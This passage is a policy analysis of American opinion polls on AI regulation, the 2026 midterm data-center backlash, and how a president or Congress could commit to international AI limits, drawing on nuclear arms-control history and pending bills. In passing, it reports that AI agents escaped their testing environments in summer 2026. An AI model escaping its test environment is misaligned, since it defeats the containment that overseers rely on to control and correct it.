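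### Experiments about AI

Two large experiments have tested what kinds of AI agreement people prefer. Both used a conjoint design, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices.

For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States and five other countries between June and August 2024. They varied how many countries would join an agreement, who would lead it and how governments would enforce it. Across the whole sample, people most strongly preferred wide participation, and they preferred UN leadership to leadership by the United States, China or the EU. But the smallest agreement had 40 members, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react if two or three middle powers went first.

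Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found less American enthusiasm for international rules. Their December 2025 experiment included 14,239 people in seven countries, 2,012 of them Americans. In the whole sample, proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-percentage-point advantage, about four times the advantage of international rules over national ones. Americans shared the preference for safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

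These results are compatible, because a person may see no special need for an international agreement but want most countries to belong if there is one. The Americans in these experiments were not told that a foreign government had already acted, so neither experiment tests Amadori's claim directly.

Americans may also have few firm views about who should be in charge of AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. In the same survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten. Evidently, people can want the United States to lead in AI and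 still trust an international body to manage it.

The effect of a foreign example probably depends on the country. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) found that Americans trusted their own government most on AI governance, then the EU, and China least. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, which has a partisan sponsor, 74% did not trust China to comply with limits on AI. Campaigners could best answer the objection that American restraint lets China win by pointing to a Chinese halt, but many Americans would not believe in it. A British or Canadian halt would be easier to believe, but would not answer that objection.

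### Why the effect can disappear outside a survey

In an experiment, people read about a foreign policy seconds before they give their opinion. In ordinary life, they may never read about it, or may forget it before they vote. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, ran in different parts of the state. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. A single news report about a British law is unlikely to have a longer-lasting effect than a week of advertising.

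Tingley and Tomz cite the political scientist David Victor's observation that most people did not know about the major steps China and India were taking to control emissions. They suggest that publicizing these steps could raise American support for climate policy. ControlAI could similarly use some of its American advertising to tell people what another country has done on AI. The foreign example would give the campaign a message, and the campaign would make more Americans aware of the example, so each would be more useful with the other.

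Opponents would supply messages of their own. When Barack Obama proposed his health reform in 2009, its supporters could point to the many rich countries with universal health insurance. Opponents ran an advertisement in which a Canadian woman said she had gone to the United States for treatment because she could not wait for it at home. Americans who heard about Canada's health system during that debate often heard it presented as a warning.

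Such a rival message already exists in the AI debate. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. In the October poll it describes, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competition with China highly important, and less likely to think AI was developing too fast. These gaps may come from Trump's argument or from older differences between the parties. Either way, they suggest that Republicans and Democrats would hear news of a foreign ban with different ideas about what the United States risks by slowing down.

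It is uncertain how much the China argument changes minds. In the New Majority poll, support for the fastest possible AI development rose by 14 points after the pollsters raised the prospect of China leading in AI, though it remained a minority view. The pollsters did not assign the message at random, so other parts of the questionnaire may have contributed. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a randomised experiment from 2018 in which messages about an arms race with China mostly made little difference. At that time, ordinary Americans had not yet used a chatbot like ChatGPT or heard presidents argue about AI.

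*Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) reports experiments in the United States and China in which other countries' behaviour also affected support for climate policy only in some circumstances. All these experiments measured which side people took, but ControlAI's plan also depends on how important people consider the issue.

### Influence that bypasses voters

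Officials, legislators and companies can learn from foreign rules that the public has never heard of. On 26 October 2023 the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an institute to test advanced AI models for dangers. Six days later the Biden administration announced an American one. President Biden had already ordered related work on testing, so the British plan may have influenced the timing and the name more than the decision. Still, both governments acted without waiting for voters to demand it.

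American legislators also borrow from foreign laws. Colorado's 2024 AI law placed duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems, a category that the EU's AI Act had made familiar. Technology companies objected, and in 2025 the state postponed the law before it took effect. Foreign rules can also make companies more willing to accept similar rules in the United States. Companies that already have to assess risks and report incidents under EU law would face little extra cost from similar American duties, and might prefer their domestic competitors to face them as well. They would still have little reason to accept a halt to AI development.

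This route can also lead away from regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that fear of falling behind China has become a powerful argument against AI rules in both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Both senators were reacting, without prompting from voters, to China's technology rather than its laws. Officials who think this way might see a British ban as removing a competitor. A verified Chinese halt would be much harder for them to dismiss, because it would remove their main reason for racing.

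Step 3 of the critic's argument, that foreign events short of war create little domestic pressure, is therefore probably partly right. A foreign AI law would be unlikely to influence American voters by itself, mainly because few would hear of it. But the experiments suggest that a minority might respond if someone told them about it, and officials would know of it without being told. The critic can reasonably conclude that a campaign abroad needs an American campaign to publicise its results. The work abroad would still be useful, because it would give the American campaign a foreign example to publicise.

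## What Americans think about AI and whether they vote on it

Most Americans already want the government to regulate AI more strictly, so an American campaign for international limits would not first have to persuade them that AI needs rules. It is less clear that they want other countries involved, or that many of them vote on the issue. In the November 2026 midterm elections, over half of voters said AI data centers were a major factor in their choice, but a few weeks earlier hardly anyone had named AI as the most important issue.

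### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little.

In May, Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters, and 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When they had to choose, 80% wanted the rules to put the public interest first, while 19% preferred to promote innovation. 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, and 51% thought the federal government should.

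People who vote seem to want more regulation than people who don't. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,840 registered voters, which used voter files to check who had voted in the 2024 elections. "Significant" regulation was supported by 50% of those who didn't vote in the general election, 59% of those who did, and 71% of those who had voted in a primary. Primaries have low turnout and choose the parties' candidates, so a member of Congress with a safe seat has more reason to worry about primary voters than about the public as a whole.

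Answers to broader questions about AI depend much more on the wording. In the Verasight survey, 48% said AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but in the Annenberg survey only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years. Verasight made people choose between benefits and harms, while Annenberg also let them answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, which 32% did.

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, reports a similar contrast in its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. Asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% of Americans were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure.

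The same deck suggests that mentioning AI can raise people's concern. In March, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, while only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason in that time. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since "any reason" includes AI.

All these surveys came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several companies escaped their testing environments. An October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but 57% had already said so in a Blue Rose poll early in the year. The incidents may have made people surer of their views, but these two polls do not show that the incidents changed many minds.

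### What a forced choice leaves out

Groups that campaign for AI regulation also commission polls. The AI Policy Institute, one such group, commissioned a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June and reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Most questions offered a choice between two policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When standards were not an option, they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

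The survey's descriptions of the policies made standards more appealing. It described standards as addressing extreme risks, including AI that evades human control, while the option of no regulation made users responsible for everything. A voter who believes standards would keep AI under control has little reason to want a ban as well, but ControlAI and supporters of milder rules disagree about whether standards would do that. The pairs also presented standards and a ban as alternatives, although a law could set standards for existing systems and ban more powerful ones. As the institute describes them, neither policy involved any other country.

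In the same survey, 57% favoured banning a local data center that a company would otherwise build under no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards. The institute concludes that people object to data centers without rules. That may be true of the 19% who switched, but the safeguards covered safety, transparency and workers, so the result doesn't show what people would accept in return for noise or higher electricity bills.

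In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. That is close to what ControlAI wants, and it looks inconsistent with only 21% preferring a ban to standards. The results differ partly because people tend to agree with statements a pollster puts to them, and few would defend building something uncontrollable. The ban is also broader, since it would stop every system more powerful than today's, while the statement would stop only smarter-than-human AI, and only until it was shown to be controllable.

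### Limits that involve other countries

Americans are almost evenly divided on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In the Fox poll, 51% favoured coordination and 49% wanted the United States to act independently, a difference well within the margin of error. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and about six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone, while independents split 50–50. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also found no clear American preference between national and international rules.

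The party gap of about 20 points on coordination is unusually large for a question about AI. Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions. Agreement on domestic rules may therefore not extend to a treaty. Fox's question was also vague about what coordination would involve, so some people may have imagined sharing test results with Britain, and others letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

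Competition with China turns fewer voters against AI regulation than politicians often assume. In an April Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the company's 2025 survey, majorities also favored keeping the American lead and slowing China's development.

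This is stronger evidence of support for strict American rules than for a treaty. Voters who would accept those rules even if China raced ahead may see an agreement with Beijing as an improvement or as an unnecessary complication, and Change Research's question does not distinguish between the two.

When Blue Rose put the trade-off in terms of jobs, 58% wanted the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits. 20% preferred incentives to help America "outcompete the rest of the world" in AI, even if the companies profited while eliminating American jobs. Trump voters also preferred helping workers, by 50% to 24%. The result probably understates how much people care about national leadership in AI, because few would vote to lose their own jobs for it.

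A pause is less popular with Trump's most committed supporters, the voters he would be least willing to disappoint. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of people who identify with the MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause.

| What people supported | Poll | Share |
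|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | AI Policy Institute | 82% |
| Urgent federal action on AI regulation | Fox News | 77% |
| More regulation than the government has so far adopted | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% |
| A temporary ban, if the alternative is no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% |
| Coordination with other countries, if the alternative is acting alone | Fox News | 51% |
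| A ban on more powerful systems, if the alternative is mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% |

Depending on how the question is asked, either most Americans or only a fifth support a ban on more powerful AI. The lower figure is the better guide to how people would react to a real bill, because Congress would normally be choosing between a ban and some milder rule. However, that figure excludes anyone who wanted both.

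### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

A politician can safely ignore a popular demand if few people base their votes on it. Early in 2026, Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by their importance to Americans, but AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Voters still rarely brought up AI unprompted. In July, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported what registered voters, answering in their own words, most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. The economy came first with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9% and immigration with 7%. AI did not reach 4%.

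The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation of AI, cites two later polls to argue that AI did not define the election. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, under 1% of respondents called AI and data centers the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked AI and data centers tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

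Since 29% of voters in the Gallup poll called climate change extremely important, at least that many presumably said the same of AI. More than a quarter of voters can thus consider an issue extremely important even if almost none of them consider it the most important.

AI scored higher still in the exit poll, which asked about each issue separately. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But the cost of living and corruption were each a major factor for about nine in ten, and the war with Iran was for about three-quarters (CBS News, 2026). Cato notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls. *2026 United States elections* explains that the main networks' figures all come from one shared survey.

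| When (2026) | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Rate the importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| July | Name one topic for candidates to discuss | Under 4% |
| October | Give the most important issue for their vote | Under 1% |
| Before the election | Rate 11 issues | 10th |
| November | Say how far AI data centers affected their vote | A major factor for over half |

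The rows do not form a trend, because each poll asked a different question. Of these pollsters, only Blue Rose compared AI's importance with its own figure from a year before. Small changes would be hard to interpret in any case, because the issues voters rank first can shift a lot within a month. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), the share of voters who named the economy as their top issue fell from 38% to 27% between June and July.

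Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* reports that 62% of people who voted Democratic called corruption crucial to their vote, and 59% said the same of the cost of living. Fewer than three in ten called AI data centers crucial. That is well behind the leading issues, but immigration enforcement, a major issue in American politics, was also crucial to only 28%.

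ControlAI's estimate of its chances assumes that superintelligence becomes one of the ten most salient issues in the country. AI's tenth place in the Gallup poll does not meet that condition, since Gallup offered only 11 issues. Blue Rose's longer list is a better test, and AI would have had to climb 19 places on it since January to reach the top ten. Both rankings also cover AI as a whole, so someone angry about a data center or worried about her job would have rated AI highly without thinking about superintelligence.

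### What voters had in mind

The exit poll asked about AI data centers, so its results say more about buildings than about the systems that run in them. The best evidence on what people dislike about data centers comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. It found that 65% opposed construction of data centers in their communities. The researchers then asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

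| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment, such as heavy water use | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise and ugly buildings | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only distrust of AI is closely related to the aims of an international halt, and even that category is broad. It includes a person who wanted AI to be better regulated and proven safe before companies deploy it on a massive scale. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year.

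Some people want AI development to continue but do not want a data center near their home. Most MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll wanted development to continue, yet more of them opposed a data center within ten miles of their home (40%) than supported one (29%). Across the electorate, 63% did not want one nearby and 13% did. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) found a less lopsided split when it asked 3,915 likely voters in late October whether new data centers were good or bad for the country, with 52% answering bad and 26% good.

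The exit poll shows the same mixture. Among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 88% would oppose a data center in their community and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society. At least 23% of them (88 − 65) must therefore oppose a local data center without expecting AI to do mostly harm. Still, CBS News found that voters who expected AI to help society were more open to having a data center nearby.

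More Americans worry about jobs than the list of objections to data centers suggests. In the Verasight survey, 78% expected AI to increase unemployment. In a February poll by Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm, 62% said AI would eliminate more jobs than it created and 9% said it would create more. But the concern is mostly about other people or the future. Only 41% of workers in the Annenberg survey were even somewhat worried about losing their own jobs or hours to AI.

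Most Americans also fear superintelligence when a pollster brings it up. In a Blue Rose poll, 69% said AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, while 17% said it would be mostly beneficial. Since the fear already exists, ControlAI would have to make people think about it often enough to affect their votes. No result from the midterms shows that it did affect them.

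### The ballot measures

Voters in several states approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centers and similar facilities, according to Talking Points Memo. Few causes win that consistently, and the measures passed in places as different as California, Kansas and North Dakota.

The total is a limited measure of national opinion. According to Cato, more than half of the successful measures, 21, were in Ohio. Local opponents also tend to put a question on the ballot where they expect to win. The measures varied considerably. Some banned data centers or suspended construction, while others only required official approval or changed zoning rules. The one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage, and a moratorium in Maine lasts just 180 days.

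Accounts of the Ohio votes differ. Talking Points Memo refers to an outright ban on data center construction in the state, while Cato describes a mix of city and county bans, moratoriums and milder rules. Cato's description is more plausible, because a statewide ban would have made most of the local measures pointless.

None of these measures limits what a developer may train, and a company can comply by building somewhere else. The measures show that people will vote against data centers when they vote on that question alone, but in an election for Congress they have to weigh data centers against everything else they care about.

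### Whether AI changed the result

Democrats Sherrod Brown, who won the Ohio Senate seat, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, both made data centers a central part of their campaigns. In Ohio, 55% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as did 57% in Texas. These voters were also more likely than others to choose the Democrat, according to Cato.

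But the figures are close to the national one, so the two campaigns do not seem to have made the issue much more important than it was elsewhere. Brown's result does not stand out either, because he gained less than his party did nationally. He won by about five points on the nearly complete count that ABC News published, after losing his 2024 Senate race by a little under four, an improvement of about nine points. The national exit poll figures imply that Democrats led the House vote by about ten points, after trailing by almost three in 2024, an improvement of about thirteen.

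This is a rough comparison. Brown ran far ahead of Kamala Harris in Ohio in 2024, so he had fewer lost voters to win back. Without the data center issue, he might have gained less, or he might have done just as well by talking about prices.

The exit poll cannot show whether opposition to data centers changed how people voted, because it records opinions and votes at a single moment. Most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one in their area and still voted Republican. A Democrat who would have voted for her party anyway could truthfully call data centers a major factor in her vote. CBS News (2026) attributes the result mainly to frustration with the economy and to voters treating the election as a referendum on Trump.

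In the August survey, 48% of opponents of data centers intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centers still predicted support for Democrats after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. They rightly call this an association, because someone who distrusts big business, for instance, may dislike both data centers and the Republican Party, whatever the party's policy on AI.

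Voters also find it hard to choose on an issue when they see no difference between the parties. In July, 51% of adults told Daniller and colleagues that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the most for any of 12 subjects. About half of Democratic House voters said in November that neither party was better able to handle AI. The parties' candidates moved closer together on data centers. Trump strongly supported new construction, but many Republicans running for Congress distanced themselves from it as the election approached.

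Climate Power, an environmental group, claims a clearer Democratic advantage. Its exit poll of voters in battleground races put Democrats 21 points ahead on data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group would like Democrats to believe this, but its figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the others, because a party can be well ahead of its rival on an issue while many voters trust neither.

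Randomised experiments are better at isolating cause. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose tested over 1,000 political videos in surveys and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics. The effect of a video in a survey may not last until election day, and Blue Rose has an interest in selling such advice. Its example of an effective video warns of mass unemployment and promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing at the expense of the companies that profit from AI. The video does not mention superintelligence or other countries.

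### Money from the AI industry

AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence the election. The best-known committee, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on a campaign if it does not coordinate with the candidate. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light national rules over differing state laws. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

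*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Voters may have resented the industry's support for a candidate. In the *National Pre-election Study*, 62% said a single person should not be allowed to donate hundreds of millions of dollars to a campaign. But money usually has less effect in general elections, where most people vote by party, and any committee that backed many Republicans would have lost many races.

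The committees' advertisements are also an imperfect test of opinion on AI, because industry groups often campaign on other subjects. In 2024, cryptocurrency companies funded about $40 million of advertising to unseat Sherrod Brown, and the advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. A candidate can survive such a campaign even if voters don't share their views on technology. Still, members of Congress who feared losing their seats for supporting AI regulation have less reason to fear that after 2026.

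### From concern at home to limits abroad

Concern about AI is widespread in the United States, but it does not yet amount to a demand for international limits. In the Fox poll, 77% of voters thought regulation was urgent and 51% wanted to coordinate with other countries, so between 28% (77 + 51 − 100) and 51% held both views and might support such limits. Even 28% would be a respectable base for a campaign. But under 1% of voters treated AI as the most important issue, so hardly any of these people can have been choosing their representatives mainly because of it.

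The voters who dislike data centers most may not be eager for diplomacy. Among people who voted for House Democrats in 2026, 49% wanted the United States to be less active in foreign affairs and 38% wanted it more active. Many were probably thinking of the war with Iran, and might welcome a treaty that reduced the danger of another conflict. A candidate would have to argue that a treaty would do this, because opposing a local data center does not lead voters to that conclusion.

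Blocking data centers could make an international limit harder to enforce. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where the government can inspect and regulate it directly. Cato warns that local bans may send investment abroad and cites Google's $15 billion expansion of data centers in Malaysia, though Google may have had other reasons for that project. If bans moved a large share of new chips overseas, Washington would need foreign governments' help to monitor those chips. If bans instead delayed construction everywhere, they would slow the growth of compute, which is part of what supporters of a halt want.

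The critic's advice to campaign "on terms that American voters notice" therefore has a drawback. The AI issues voters notice are data centers, bills and jobs, and politicians can respond to all three without negotiating with other countries. The belief that a superintelligence built in any country would endanger Americans leads more naturally to a treaty. Many Americans seem ready to accept that belief when a pollster raises the subject, so a president who wanted to negotiate could point to public support. But voters are not yet likely to punish a president who refuses.

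## How public support could become American action

Step 2 of the argument holds that the government acts only under domestic pressure. If that is right, voters' weak demand for international limits on AI is a serious obstacle. The United States has several ways to commit itself to a limit, and how serious the obstacle is depends on whose agreement the chosen way would need.

### Who can block a commitment

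The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 when all 100 vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 seats from January 2027. A treaty that all of them supported would still need 11 Republican votes. The president can also decline to send a treaty to the Senate, or to ratify it after the vote.

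A treaty to halt AI development would probably need an ordinary law as well, because it would restrict private companies. For example, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress had to pass a separate act in 1998 to make private chemical plants admit inspectors.

Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. Congress approved the 1972 cap on American and Soviet missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses. Other executive agreements rest on the president's authority alone, so they can be made quickly but are also easy to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, and the United States has since left it, rejoined and left again. A 1961 law bars presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or new legislation, though nobody has tested whether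 it applies to a halt to private AI development.

A law needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, and 41 senators can usually block one by refusing to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, so to override a veto they would need up to 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate.

Export rules need the fewest people, as the Commerce Department showed when it took Fable 5 away from foreign users with one letter.

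| Route | Who must agree | Who can block it | How a later president can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of senators present | The president or 34 senators | Usually by giving notice |
| Executive agreement with Congress | The president and both houses | The president, either house or 41 senators | Usually by giving notice |
| Executive agreement without Congress | The president | The president | By leaving it |
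| Ordinary law | Both houses and the president | Either house, 41 senators, or the president unless Congress overrides him | Only with Congress |
| Export rules | The Commerce Department, under the president | The president, the courts, or Congress by passing a law | By issuing new rules |

The president can block every route except a law passed over his veto. Such a law could restrict American companies, but it would not produce an international agreement, because Congress cannot make a president negotiate. Voters who want a halt therefore have to influence the president or elect a different one in 2028.

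### Fallout and the test ban

The campaign against nuclear testing is a possible example of public influence on American policy. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A protest movement grew in the United States over the next few years. Scientists signed petitions, and researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. In November 1961 about 50,000 women in some 60 cities went on strike for a day.

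The movement's early results were mixed. President Eisenhower suspended testing in 1958, and the Soviet Union did the same. But the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and President Kennedy resumed American tests in the atmosphere the following April, less than six months after the women's strike.

Much of what changed before Kennedy's offer of June 1963 happened abroad. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and Kennedy hoped a test ban would make it harder for China to build a bomb. Protest had made a ban more attractive politically, but he might have wanted one anyway.

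Kennedy feared the Senate would reject the treaty, so he set out to create public pressure himself once negotiators had agreed on a text. He explained the treaty on television the next day and encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it. He also promised the military chiefs that underground testing would continue and that the United States would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. By September about eight in ten Americans supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

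Kennedy chose the policy before he built support for it, which is partly the reverse of what step 2 describes. A president who wanted an agreement on AI could do the same, and would start with a public that already favours regulation.

### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's talks

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is a harder test, because the president opposed its demand. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) traces the movement to a four-page proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had used technical arguments against individual weapons, and had often asked the United States to act alone. Forsberg thought a simple demand on both countries would be far more popular.

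In 1980 activists put a proposal for a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later freeze votes covered about a third of the American electorate, and nearly all passed. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to New York's Central Park. Supporters included unions, retired admirals and advocates of a balanced budget. Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar's view that religious groups mattered most.

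The movement did not win a nuclear freeze. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

But Reagan's policy did change. He proposed talks on strategic weapons in May 1982, a month before the Central Park march. In January 1984 he publicly called for better relations with Moscow, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles.

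Explanations for this turn differ. Reagan hated nuclear weapons. A NATO exercise in November 1983 alarmed Soviet leaders, and Reagan was disturbed to learn how much they feared an attack. Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on arms. Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up, which the freeze movement opposed. Some of these explanations are compatible, since protest could have encouraged Reagan to offer talks in 1982 while Gorbachev made a treaty possible in 1987.

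A single case cannot separate these causes, so it helps to compare many decisions. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, examined when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Other researchers had often treated domestic politics as a constraint on leaders who already knew what they wanted, but Knopf asked whether protest could change what leaders wanted. Using case studies and a statistical analysis that included several possible causes, he found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek arms control.

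This is the best evidence for a moderate version of step 2, in which public pressure makes action more likely. It does not show that the government acts only under pressure. The result also concerns decisions to seek talks, and many of those decisions never led to a treaty. Protest tends to grow when war seems close, and the danger of war gives leaders their own reason to negotiate. A statistical analysis can control for that danger only as well as it measures it.

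Campaigners have begun to copy the nuclear freeze movement. The advocacy group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign at the start of December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The choice of model has critics. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity."

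Reagan objected that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages and leave Moscow with no reason to accept cuts. With AI, Beijing would have more reason to raise this objection, because it is behind. China also has no equivalent of the Central Park march, so protest would put much more pressure on Washington than on Beijing. Forsberg's movement had the same weakness, but she could at least answer that her proposal bound both sides.

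### Why hawks find arms control easier to sell

The Senate approved Reagan's 1987 treaty by 93 votes to 5. His reputation as an opponent of arms control probably helped, much as Nixon's anti-communism had protected him when he went to China.

The reasoning behind this idea is about information. Most voters and many senators cannot judge a complicated treaty, so they consider who recommends it. Suppose half of all possible treaties are good for the country. A hawk would sign 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, while a dove would sign 95% and 70% (all invented figures). If the hawk signs, the chance that the treaty is good is

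0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%

If the dove signs, it is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7) = 58%

The dove may have negotiated exactly the same treaty, but the signature is less reassuring.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines how far this limits doves. It models ratification with and without side payments from the president, and compares the model with historical evidence. It concludes that doves face a credibility gap when they propose arms reductions, but can close it by winning the endorsement of legislators who understand the subject. Those legislators can ask for something in return, which is the premium in the title.

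While seeking Republican votes for the New START treaty with Russia in 2010, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Kennedy had made promises to the military chiefs for a similar purpose.

Hawks can still fail to get a better agreement, despite their advantage. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models negotiations before an election and finds that hawks may reject a deal that would benefit both countries, because they can credibly threaten to walk away and renegotiate later. In extreme cases, they end up with worse deals than doves. This problem should apply less to Trump, who cannot run again, than to a hawkish successor in a first term.

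Senators can also become so hostile to treaties that even a president's reputation as a hawk may not win them over. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to find which combinations of conditions went with each outcome. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War.

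Trump could sell an AI treaty to Republicans more easily than any Democrat could, but he doesn't want one. A Democrat elected in 2028 would need endorsements from senators known for their toughness on China to get a treaty ratified. In return, they might ask for tighter chip controls or more money for military AI, and either would make the treaty less attractive to China.

### The bills before Congress

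No AI treaty is before the Senate, so the closest thing to American action is ordinary legislation. Three bills from 2026 cover most of the range of proposals.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would require | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Federal charters for advanced developers and approval before each release | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until rules exist |
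| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | A working means of shutting systems down | Systems that have caused certain catastrophic incidents |

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a halt. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that people who violated the bill's ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies might have to surrender their technology for destruction. Sanders modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also ban AI systems that build better AI systems. Sanders separately urged Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping.

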